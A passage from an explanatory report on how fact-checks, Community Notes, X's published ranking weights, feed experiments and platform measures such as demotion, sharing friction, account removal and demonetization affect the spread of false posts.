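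Publishing an explanation may not be enough either. X requires a note to link to a source, but state and local government sites and social media platforms often block automated visitors. If an official answers a rumor on Facebook within minutes, DiResta's program can't read the answer and has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information on a page it can open. Her program did submit a note on the Talarico claim, but only after people had established the facts.

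Officials could avoid part of this delay by letting fact-checking programs read their sites and by publishing explanations faster. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a Rumor Control page that answered viral election claims, drawing on its contacts with local officials. DiResta also expects AI programs to start asking election officials for comment themselves. That would speed up the request, though an official would still need time to find out what had happened.

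### How the choice of cases shapes the picture

Journalists rarely write about false posts that early corrections kept small. ISD's hurricane sample has the same bias because it included only high-engagement posts. Suppose 100 false posts would all go viral without notes, and 50 of them receive early notes that keep 40 small. A researcher who then samples viral posts will find 60, of which only 10 have notes, so coverage will look like 17% instead of 50%. A distortion this large is unlikely given the small measured effects of notes on X, but even a weaker one would make early notes look rarer and less useful than they are.

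Reports about chatbots also tend to focus on striking mistakes. Indicator advises against relying on a single answer from Grok about breaking news or images of conflict, but also notes research suggesting that Grok's checks may be right more often than wrong across many posts. The airport video is consistent with both points, since about two thirds of the early replies did not accept the claimed damage.

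Most of the view counts are single totals taken when a reporter checked, so they rarely separate views before a correction from views after it. The cases show where a correction can fail, but not how often it fails at each point.

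## Feed experiments: what engagement-based ranking does to false posts

A correction under a post doesn't by itself stop the feed from recommending the post. X has published much of the code behind its recommendations, and researchers have tested the effects of reordering posts in people's feeds. Few of these researchers counted fabrications, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about false posts.

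### How X scores a post

For You, X's recommended feed, draws on a few thousand posts at a time, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. A model called Phoenix predicts how the viewer will react to each one. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the code made with the help of AI, counts about sixty such predictions. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of them:

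score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. X released its working weights on August 13, 2026. The table shows some of these weights, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
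| Reply or quote | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chances that a single viewer will like or report a post, not counts of what other people have done. Some people missed this after the release and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so reports need a large weight to have any influence. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.003% chance of reporting it, the like prediction adds 0.020 to the score and the report prediction subtracts 0.007.

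X then adjusts the score. For example, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and it lowers the scores of later posts by an author who already appears in the feed. The 50 highest-scoring posts go on to a final check, and the viewer gets about 35.

### When an argument props up a noted post

Suppose the typical viewer of a fabrication has a 4% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.6% chance of replying. Its score from these reactions alone is 0.060. In spring 2023, notes on X reduced likes per view by about 35%, reposts per view by 38% and replies per view by 10%. The table applies those reductions to this example, then shows what would happen if the note instead started an argument and replies rose by half.

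| | Weight | No note | Note, replies down 10% | Note, replies up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Chance of a repost | 1 | 1.0% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 0.60% | 0.54% | 0.90% |
| Score | | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.064 |

The post's score falls by 23% with the average reaction to a note but rises by 7% if the note starts an argument, even though far fewer people like or repost the post. The drop in likes and reposts lowers the score by 0.0108. To offset that, the probability of a reply must rise by 0.0108 ÷ 5, or about 0.22 percentage points, which is a 36% increase in this example.

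The break-even point used to be much lower. X's 2023 formula gave replies a weight of 13.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). At that weight, a 13% increase in replies would have been enough to break even. After the slowest quarter of notes in the 2023 data, replies per view rose by almost that much, about 12%, while likes and reposts per view fell. With the starting probabilities used here, those changes would have raised the 2023 score by about 1% but would lower today's by more than 7%.

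Replies still count for more when the viewer and the author follow each other. X then adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called this a "15x boost" in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), but under the published weights the increase is fourfold. For these viewers, a 9% rise in replies would offset the other losses. An influencer with a million followers probably follows few of them back, so the bonus matters more for false posts shared among friends.

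Other reactions could determine whether a note raises or lowers a post's score overall. If a note led one more viewer in 10,000 to report the post, the score would fall by 0.023, more than twice the loss from likes and reposts. If it led one more in 1,000 to copy the link, perhaps to show a friend an obvious fake, the score would rise by 0.020. The studies of notes counted likes, reposts and replies, and sometimes quotes, but not reports or copied links.

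A lower score also doesn't always mean fewer views. If the last post to make it into someone's feed scores 0.040, a fabrication scoring 0.046 still appears, though lower down. It drops out only of feeds where the cutoff is higher than its score. A viral fabrication often starts with a much higher score than other posts, so it can lose a quarter of that score and still appear in most of the same feeds.

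### Whether the note itself counts

X could also directly lower the ranking of posts that have notes. Chuai and colleagues found no such penalty in the ranking code they examined. Neither Antipov nor *A Like Is Worth 0.5* mentions one in the August 2026 release, but neither lists everything in the code, and nobody outside X can confirm that the published code is exactly what the company runs. Notes probably affect ranking on X only through users' reactions.

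X does restrict some posts through a separate filter, which uses labels for spam, malicious links, hate speech, violations of its civic integrity rules and other problems. Some labels keep a post out of strangers' recommendations but leave it visible to the author's followers. A false claim about voting could lose reach because of its label, whether or not it had a note. Bell (2026) reports in *X is testing a tool* that X is testing a way for users to see such restrictions on their own posts.

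The criteria behind some labels are less clear. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depended on something the company had not released. For example, Grok labeled posts as "spam" or "low quality", but the release defined neither term. The August 2026 release supplied the missing ranking weights. It is harder to tell whether a published note influences any of Grok's judgments.

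The 2025 code also removed posts older than 48 hours before ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the newer code sets different age limits for different sources of posts. If most recommendations still happen within two days, a note that appears after 46 hours, like those on the hurricane posts, can hardly affect them. A note that appears after 20 minutes could affect nearly all of them, but only to the extent that it changes how users react to the post.

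When Meta began testing notes in March 2025, it said they would not affect how widely a post spread, unlike its fact-checkers' "false" ratings. Meta describes notes as separate from its content moderation, which still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. A fabrication outside those categories can carry a note and keep its normal place in the feed, though it could rank lower if the note reduces engagement. Meta's current ranking weights do not appear to be public, so a calculation like the one for X isn't possible.

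### Ranked feeds and chronological feeds

The simplest way to study ranking is to compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts a person follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected tweets from the top of each person's ranked timeline, along with the tweets a chronological timeline would have shown. Participants rated both sets without switching feeds.

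Of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% showed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological timeline. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, and said these tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. Re-sorting the tweets by what participants said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but may have reinforced echo chambers by favoring people's own side.

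Milli and colleagues measured how divisive posts were, but not whether they were true. An angry post can be accurate, and the Venezuelan clip of grateful crowds was false but not angry. Their result makes it plausible that engagement ranking favors fabrications designed to provoke outrage, but they didn't estimate its effect on false posts in general.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring exposure to false content, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They worked with Meta to randomly assign some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds on Facebook and also rose on Instagram. Uncivil content fell on Facebook. The chronological feed had no significant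 effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms, which limited the increase in total exposure. If they viewed a fifth fewer posts, a two-thirds rise in the untrustworthy share would still mean they saw about a third more untrustworthy posts. Facebook's algorithm predicted engagement, but it also demoted some posts, including those that fact-checkers had rated false. A purely chronological feed removes both the engagement ranking and the demotions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement.

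### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's algorithm was also unusually strict during part of the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They found that these changes had reduced the share of misinformation in ordinary users' feeds by at least 24%. They argued that readers of the original study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

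The random assignment is still sound despite the criticism. People with the chronological feed did see more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the algorithm in use at the time, but this might not hold in an ordinary month.

A rough calculation suggests that the chronological feed might still show more untrustworthy content than the normal algorithm, though by a smaller margin. If the emergency measures had cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the study, the normal algorithm would have shown about 1.32 times as much as the stricter one. The chronological feed showed about 1.67 times as much as the stricter one, or about a quarter more than the normal algorithm would have shown. The measures would have needed to cut untrustworthy content by about 40% to account for the whole difference. But 24% was a minimum, and the measures probably also changed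 what friends shared, which would have affected the chronological feeds too. It therefore remains uncertain which feed would show more untrustworthy content in normal times.

Even a firm answer would apply to sources, not individual claims. An unreliable website can publish a true story. An AI-generated video uploaded directly to Facebook may have no website behind it, so the Venezuelan clip might not have counted as untrustworthy content.

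### Newer experiments on X

Ranking appears to affect political views on X, though it didn't on Meta's platforms. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and shifted toward more conservative positions. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing side.

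Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed. A ranking system can influence what people see even after they turn it off. The experiment measured opinions and engagement, so it doesn't show whether one feed contained more fabrications than the other.

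In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked feeds on X without the company's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that changed the order of their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others. Moving the posts in either direction shifted feelings toward the other party by more than two points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

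Researchers could use the same tool, an extension, to move posts with a published note down the feed as soon as the note appeared, then compare what people saw and believed with a group whose feeds were unchanged. This would measure individual exposure well, but it couldn't measure the effect on a post's total reach, because everyone outside the experiment would still see and share the post as usual. The chronological-feed experiments have a similar limitation. If a platform reordered everyone's feed, fewer people might pass a false post on, and the total effect could be larger than the effect measured in an experiment on a small share of users.

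Another study, in August 2026, focused on replies. Ziv Epstein and his coauthors recruited a nationally representative sample of 715 Americans and examined how the posts in their X feeds related to their values, according to 404 Media (2026). The ranked feed showed them "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and showed more of it to Democrats, for unclear reasons. The researchers attribute the ragebait to X treating different kinds of engagement unequally.

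Bier replied that the finding was out of date. He acknowledged that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, because angry replies led X to show people more of the same. He said the boost for friends' posts had since cut ragebait dramatically, but Engadget's reporter still saw plenty of it. X had given no formal response, and a former executive's statement is weak evidence of how large the reduction was. However, his account of the old problem matches the worked example, in which people arguing with a post can keep its score up.

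### Ranking by thoughtfulness, agreement or choice

Li and Gao propose a different remedy, based on how the formula combines reactions. It adds them up, so a post with many expected likes can score as well as one with many expected replies. With X's current weights, a post with an 8% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.070, the same as a post with chances of 2%, 1% and 1%. Li and Gao consider likes and reposts quick reactions, and replies and quotes more thoughtful ones. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for tweets that had the same total engagement but linked to high-credibility sites.

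Researchers rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation and tried several ways of scoring tweets. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. A "gate" that lowered the scores of tweets unlikely to attract enough replies and quotes worked much better. It moved exposure away from low-credibility tweets without reducing total engagement or the exposure of mainstream sources. The result held across 46 robustness checks, but no platform has tested the gate on real users.

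The gate would probably work less well on a fabrication with a note. In the worked example, an average note raises replies from 11% to 14% of all likes, reposts and replies, because people stop liking and reposting sooner than they stop replying. The disputed post would therefore look slightly more thoughtful under Li and Gao's rule. The evidence on ragebait also gives reason to doubt that replying usually takes much reflection. Like Guess and colleagues, Li and Gao judged tweets by source, so their measure doesn't cover a fake video with no link.

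Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In June 2025, X was testing an algorithm, built on Community Notes, to spotlight such posts, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). This could limit the spread of a fabrication that one political side loves and the other rejects, without waiting for anyone to write a note. But agreement is a poor test of truth when neither side knows the facts. A touching post about a fake rescue after an earthquake could appeal to everyone and rank highly.

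Users could also choose their own ranking. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduce MySky, a tool for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how their feed works and change it. Someone could use it to see fewer doubtful posts. But the people most likely to believe or share fabrications may be the least interested in doing so, and their choices also affect what their followers see.

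### The algorithm or its users

Those who consider ranking the main driver can point to incentives as well as experiments. Platforms earn more when people stay longer, and Li and Gao cite a theoretical model in which a platform that maximizes engagement favors filter bubbles that amplify misinformation. They also cite an audit of Twitter that documented how low-credibility content was amplified. On this view, a note may correct the people who read it, but the feed keeps showing the false post to others, so faster correction helps only if the platform changes what it rewards.

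The opposing view is that people would spread much of this material under any system. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Twitter showed tweets mainly in chronological order for most of that period and began ranking its main timeline only in 2016. The Facebook experiment also fits this view, since people saw more from untrustworthy sources when the feed simply showed what their friends and chosen pages had posted. Those choices are hard to change. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudging people who followed misinformation accounts did not change whom they followed.

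Neither argument rules out the other. The early Twitter data show that false news can outpace true news without much ranking, but they don't show how much further ranking carries it today. The For You feed now recommends many posts from strangers, which the chronological Twitter of 2010 did not. The two causes are also hard to separate because, as Gauthier and colleagues found, the algorithm introduced people to some of the accounts they chose to follow.

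## Trials and natural experiments: which platform measures reduce reach

A platform can demote a false post without waiting for readers to react to it. It can also make the post harder to share, remove the account behind it or stop paying the author. Several of these measures require a verdict on the post first, so faster checking could make them more effective.

### Demotion after a fact-check

Facebook began using outside fact-checkers in 2016 and built their verdicts into its feed ranking. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* sets out the rules, which still apply outside the United States. Meta may reduce the distribution of a post rated false, altered or partly false, and it keeps the post out of recommendation areas such as Explore and Reels. If an account repeatedly posts false or altered content, Meta moves all of that account's posts lower in the feed for 90 days, and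 lower still if the account continues. This penalty first covered pages, groups and websites, and Meta later extended it to individual users (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*, 2021).

In a 2017 email obtained by BuzzFeed News, Facebook told its fact-checking partners that rating a story false cut its future views by 80%. The email also said that a rating often took more than three days and that most views usually came before it. Facebook did not publish the data behind the 80%, and the figure is old. If it is roughly right, demotion cuts a story's total views by 16% when 20% of them are still to come, and by 64% when 80% are. A note on X, which reduces further views by an average of 13.5%, would cut the total by about 3% and 11%. On these figures, the gain from a faster check is about six times as large with Facebook's demotion as with a note on X.

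Outside researchers have found smaller effects. Vincent and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*, studied repeat offenders. They had no view counts, so they measured engagement by adding up likes, shares and comments. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes in 90 days could trigger the penalty, and they used that rule to estimate when each group or website was penalized. During those periods, engagement per post was a median of 31% lower in 138 groups, and engagement per article was 41% lower for websites in one dataset and 47% lower in another. Among groups whose administrators had publicly complained about a penalty notice, engagement per post fell by 16% after the notice.

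These estimates probably understate the penalty, because the researchers couldn't see all the strikes Facebook had counted and so misjudged some of the dates. On the other hand, a group may attract less engagement for other reasons in the months when it shares false links.

The groups' total engagement did not fall over 2021, but this is a weak test of the policy because groups moved in and out of the penalty at different times. For websites, total engagement did decline from mid-2020, but it also declined on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. The penalty also had a loophole, because a group's administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the offending post. Deletion stops the post from spreading further, but a group could leave a fabrication up until it had reached most of its audience, then delete it to clear the group's record. Vincent and colleagues suggested that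 a deleted post should still count as half a strike.

*Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018) covers a longer period and shows that engagement with false-news sites fell on Facebook relative to Twitter after the 2016 election. The relative decline appeared among the sites most likely to publish fabricated stories, but not among those with a somewhat better record. That pattern fits a policy aimed at the worst sources, but Facebook changed many things in those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of demotion.

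### What one agency's checks achieved

The more recent *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cage, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) compares individual stories that AFP fact-checked with stories it considered but set aside. The researchers worked with AFP from December 2021 to June 2023. One of them joined its French fact-checking team for that period and recorded details of 944 false or doubtful stories that the team considered, according to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. AFP set stories aside because, for example, it had no time to check them or could not find definitive evidence.

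Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories rated "False". The comparison between stories that are easy to refute and stories without definitive evidence is imperfect, because the two may spread differently. The researchers also compared posts within the checked stories, which avoids some of this problem.

An 8% reduction is modest for a system that combined a label with demotion, and delay could explain much of why it wasn't larger. If demotion halved a story's further spread, an 8% cut in the total would mean that only 16% of the spread was still to come when the check took effect. Alternatively, demotion may have been much weaker by then than the old 80% figure suggests. Meta has not disclosed exactly how a false rating affects distribution, and Indicator reports that the company has softened its public wording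 about penalties.

On Facebook, a published check also more than doubled the deletion of posts about the story, and people who had posted about a checked story became less likely to share misinformation later. Researchers found no such lasting change among users whose posts received a Community Note on X. This may be because Facebook notified people and could lower the reach of their whole account, but the two studies also used different methods.

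### Hiding repeat offenders

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, tested a stronger measure. For three months around the 2020 US election, they removed posts by repeat offenders from the feeds of a randomly chosen half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%, but total daily views of such content fell by only a little over half, presumably because people also saw it outside their feeds. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), daily views averaged 2.6 instead of 5.6 on Facebook, and 10.6 instead of 22.9 on Instagram.

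None of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed detectably, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, polarization, and trust in the media. Even people who had previously seen the most untrustworthy content showed no change, though the estimates for them were less precise.

This is strong evidence that a platform can cut reach substantially without any visible effect on belief. But UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that the cut removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, while Facebook's emergency election measures were already limiting false content for everyone. The participants' friends also kept their ordinary feeds. And the experiment removed everything from certain sources, much of which may have been true, so it didn't test what happens when millions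 of people don't see one particular fabrication.

Untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users accounted for about 80% of all exposure to them. Most of this exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow. A platform that wants to reduce exposure could therefore focus on a minority of users, but those users may resent the intervention most.

### The end of demotion in the United States

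On April 7, 2025, Meta stopped adding new fact-check labels in the United States, according to its *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). It also stopped demoting fact-checked content for Americans and giving strikes to US accounts that shared it. It kept the right to limit some hoaxes that particularly annoy users, such as certain commercial ones.

Meta's notes carry no such penalty. The company told the newsletter Platformer that a note means only that people thought a post needed more context, not that the post is false. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* adds that Meta wanted a less "punitive" system. The first point is partly right, because contributors also attach notes to opinions and to true but incomplete claims. But a platform could demote only posts whose notes identify a fabrication. Meta instead dropped the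 penalty altogether, which removed the part of its system that faster checks would have helped most.

Meta's old fact-checking program continues elsewhere for now. Indicator found that Meta has renewed many fact-checkers' contracts to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money.

### Making sharing slower

Platforms can add friction before anyone has checked a post. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, but it can count how many times a message has been forwarded. Since April 2020, once a message has been forwarded at least five times, users have been able to forward it to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that forwards of such messages then fell by 70%. WhatsApp's figure comes from the first weeks of the pandemic, has no comparison group, and covers recipes and prayers as well as fabrications. People can also get around the limit by copying a message instead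 of forwarding it.

Twitter tried a similarly indiscriminate measure before the 2020 election. From October, anyone who tapped "retweet" first saw a box inviting them to add a comment. Twitter withdrew the change in December and said that retweets and quote tweets combined had fallen by 20%. The box slowed people down, but many of the comments they added were only one word long.

TikTok introduced a more selective version in 2021. It added a banner to videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but could not verify, and a prompt that appeared when someone tried to share one. In TikTok's own test, viewers shared the videos 24% less and liked them 7% less. The measure is useful early in a breaking story, when fact-checkers often can't reach a verdict yet, but someone still has to select the video for review.

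### A click, a reminder or a fact-check

Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, compared several kinds of friction in one experiment. During the 2022 US midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and participants could retweet one from their real accounts. Without any intervention, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% a true one. The table shows how each measure changed those figures, in percentage points.

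| Before deciding, participants | False tweets shared | True tweets shared |
|---|---|---|
| Had to make an extra click | −3.6 | No effect |
| Read a reminder that false news is common | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| Were offered a fact-check of the false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Judged the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets | −14.1 | No effect |

The fact-check cut false sharing by nearly half, but it also reduced the sharing of true tweets that nobody had questioned. Total sharing fell by about 21 points with the fact-check and by only about 3 with the reminder, which gives a company that depends on engagement a reason to prefer the reminder. But the increase in true sharing with the reminder may be partly due to the setup. Participants chose from four tweets, so someone who decided against a false one could easily pick a true one instead, while in a feed that person might share nothing.

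Guriev and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate three possible reasons for the changes. An intervention can alter what people believe about a tweet, make them care more about their reputation for accuracy, or make sharing more inconvenient. Changes in belief contributed almost nothing, even when people received a fact-check. The fact-check worked mainly by reminding people that their reputation was at stake and by adding steps to sharing.

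If that holds on real platforms, a generic reminder could prevent most of the false sharing that a fact-check prevents, and a platform could show it as soon as a post appears, without any fact-checker. But the reminder might not keep working, because participants saw it only once and regular users might soon click past it. Advertisements with a similar message also had only small effects on Facebook and Twitter.

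An earlier experiment supports this. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry and colleagues showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. Fact-checks reduced sharing by about 45%, whether reading them was required or optional, and each extra click required to share reduced it further.

The timing of a reminder seems to matter. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports a field study in which Twitter users saw a short video meant to help them resist manipulation, separate from any particular post. Afterwards, about 0.47% of the links they tweeted went to unreliable sites, the same share as for users who had not seen the video.

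### Pausing a post until someone checks it

A "circuit breaker" would limit a fast-rising post's distribution for a set time while a checker reviews it. The large estimated benefits of this measure come from simulations. No platform seems to have published a trial in which it paused a random subset of fast-rising posts.

Platforms have used pauses, however. In October 2020, Facebook reduced the distribution of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers. In a 2024 letter to Congress, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company should not have demoted the story and no longer demoted items in the United States while waiting for a check. TikTok's 2023 guidelines barred potentially very harmful misinformation from its main recommended feed while fact-checkers reviewed it. Neither company has released data on how much these pauses reduced reach.

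Pausing is routine for advertisements. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, describes an automatic 24-hour hold on every ad while software and people review it. Meta removed over 11 million ads in the European Economic Area in the second half of 2025, including more than 250,000 under its rules on harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behavior and interference with voting or the census. A reporter posting from a flood can't plan around a day's wait the way an advertiser can.

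Fast automated checking could make pauses on ordinary posts much more acceptable. Suppose a platform holds back the 1,000 fastest-rising posts each day and 50 of them are false. The other 950 also lose reach until they are cleared. If that takes 15 hours, as notes on X have on average, the platform will have suppressed a day's news. If a program does it in six minutes, most posters will barely notice. The platform would still have to choose between releasing new images that the program can't verify, which lets the best fabrications through, and holding them, which penalizes the first genuine footage of an event.

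### Removing accounts

Removing an account takes down its existing fabrications and prevents new ones without waiting for a fact-check to be published. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter suddenly removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed more than 500,000 active users before and after the removals. People who had followed the removed accounts also shared less misinformation afterward. The number of users in the panel who shared content from QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, dropped from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

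The researchers could not say how much of the decline the removals caused. The attack shocked people, Twitter banned Trump at the same time, and false claims about stopping the transfer of power lost their purpose once Joe Biden took office. Many people who had spread misinformation also left Twitter without being removed. Some may have left because of the removals, which would make their departure part of the effect. Users who leave can also take their audience elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection* describes earlier research on account removal as contradictory, although some of it found less harm even when banned users moved to other sites.

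Demand for false content can continue after a platform removes the accounts that supply it. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) found that removals reduced the number of anti-vaccine posts on Facebook, but engagement with anti-vaccine pages returned to its earlier trend by May 2021 and again by September. In groups, engagement ended up an average of 52% above the earlier trend. The removals also took down some pro-vaccine content.

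Slow removal of individual posts achieves even less. On one Facebook page studied in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, posts that Facebook later removed accounted for 91.5% of all engagement. Removal took an average of 8.5 days and prevented only an estimated 6.2% of the posts' potential engagement.

Account removal suppresses more legitimate speech than the other measures, because even prolific spreaders of misinformation post other things. In the Facebook groups that had complained of penalties, a median of 10% of links went to low-credibility sites, so closing a group at the median would remove nine other links for every low-credibility one.

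X now seems unusually favorable to misleading accounts. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that low-credibility accounts there were gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as high-credibility ones, while most other platforms showed no significant difference. The report doesn't establish why, but each new follower adds to the audience the next fabrication can reach before any note can appear.

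### Taking away the money

If a platform pays creators after their posts have run, a note that appears on the second day can still cost the author all the income from the post, even though it can't recover the views. In October 2023, Elon Musk announced that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn a share of X's revenue. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, X added a rule that creators who post videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated lose revenue sharing for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again.

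Meta's rules on earning money and advertising depend on fact-checkers. What To Fix, a group that studies how platforms pay publishers, quotes a policy under which content rated false cannot earn money. Pages, groups and websites that repeatedly post such content also lose the ability to earn and advertise. Those penalties became much weaker for American accounts when Meta stopped giving those accounts strikes. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says only that ads don't currently appear next to posts with notes.

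Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how any of these rules affects the number or reach of fabrications. Coverage, the share of false posts that receive a note, limits the rules' effect. Suppose a false post earns 70% more than a true one that takes the same effort, and the poster loses the money only if a note appears. At the 20.5% coverage that Mantzarlis found for AFP-checked posts on X, the false post would still earn about 35% more on average. Coverage would have to exceed 41% for the true post to earn more. A 90-day suspension is a stronger deterrent because it also takes the income from the creator's other posts. Neither rule deters people who post fabrications for political reasons or who aren't in a payment program.

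Withholding money restricts speech less than demotion does, since the post stays up and keeps its place in the feed. But for someone who earns a living from their posts, a mistaken 90-day suspension could be worse than losing reach on one post.

### One check for every copy

Matching software compares new posts with items that someone has already checked and applies the same label to copies. Under Meta's fact-checking program, it finds identical and nearly identical posts across Facebook and Instagram. UTS reports that Meta's partners published about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020 and that matching spread such verdicts to about 180 million pieces of content that year. If the January pace held all year, each check led to about 50,000 labels. (The true ratio is uncertain, as some labels may have come from older checks.)

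Matching copies to a fact-checked post helps most when a fabrication spreads through many separate uploads. Suppose a clip would otherwise get 5 million views on its first post and another 5 million on later copies. A fact-check arrives when the first post has had 80% of its views and the copies half of theirs, and the platform then halves the remaining views on any post it acts on. Acting only on the first post prevents 500,000 views, or 5% of the total. Including the copies prevents another 1.25 million and raises the reduction to 17.5%. No published experiment has measured the actual gain from matching.

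X automatically copies its notes to matching posts. Meta's software also finds identical or nearly identical posts, but Meta adds the note to them only if enough contributors agree that it fits. The software searches only within the same app, so a note on Facebook won't carry over to Instagram.

The extra vote helps avoid labeling accurate posts. A genuine photo of a bombed building can appear with a false caption or an accurate one, and a journalist may repost a fake to debunk it. Matching the picture alone would label all three posts. For a clip that is entirely AI-generated, the risk is lower and the extra vote mostly adds delay. Matching also repeats any error in the original check, so at 50,000 labels per check, one wrong verdict produces 50,000 wrong labels.

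### Misleading content that nobody flags

All the measures that depend on a fact-check miss content that is misleading but not false. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They combined survey experiments on 18,725 people with Facebook's exposure data to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American users. For each link, they multiplied the estimated persuasive effect by the number of people who saw it.

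Flagged falsehoods did more harm per view than unflagged misleading stories. But far more people saw the unflagged stories, so their total effect was 46 times as large. Many came from mainstream news outlets. One prominent example was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The facts were correct, but the headline implied a link that nobody had established. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-skeptical content.

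By these figures, flagged falsehoods accounted for about 2% of the combined effect (1 ÷ 47), so preventing every view of them would have left the other 98%. The fact-checking program may still have reduced their reach, since Facebook was demoting and removing flagged content at the time, which may partly explain its small audience. The study also covers links about one subject, and a fabricated war video spreads differently from a newspaper article. Its estimates of behavior are based on what people said they intended to do.

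Still, a faster fact-checker would have done little about the *Tribune* story, which contained no false claims. A platform could add context or show the story to fewer people, but demoting accurate reporting because of what readers might conclude from it would restrict speech far more than demoting a fake.

### Error and political control

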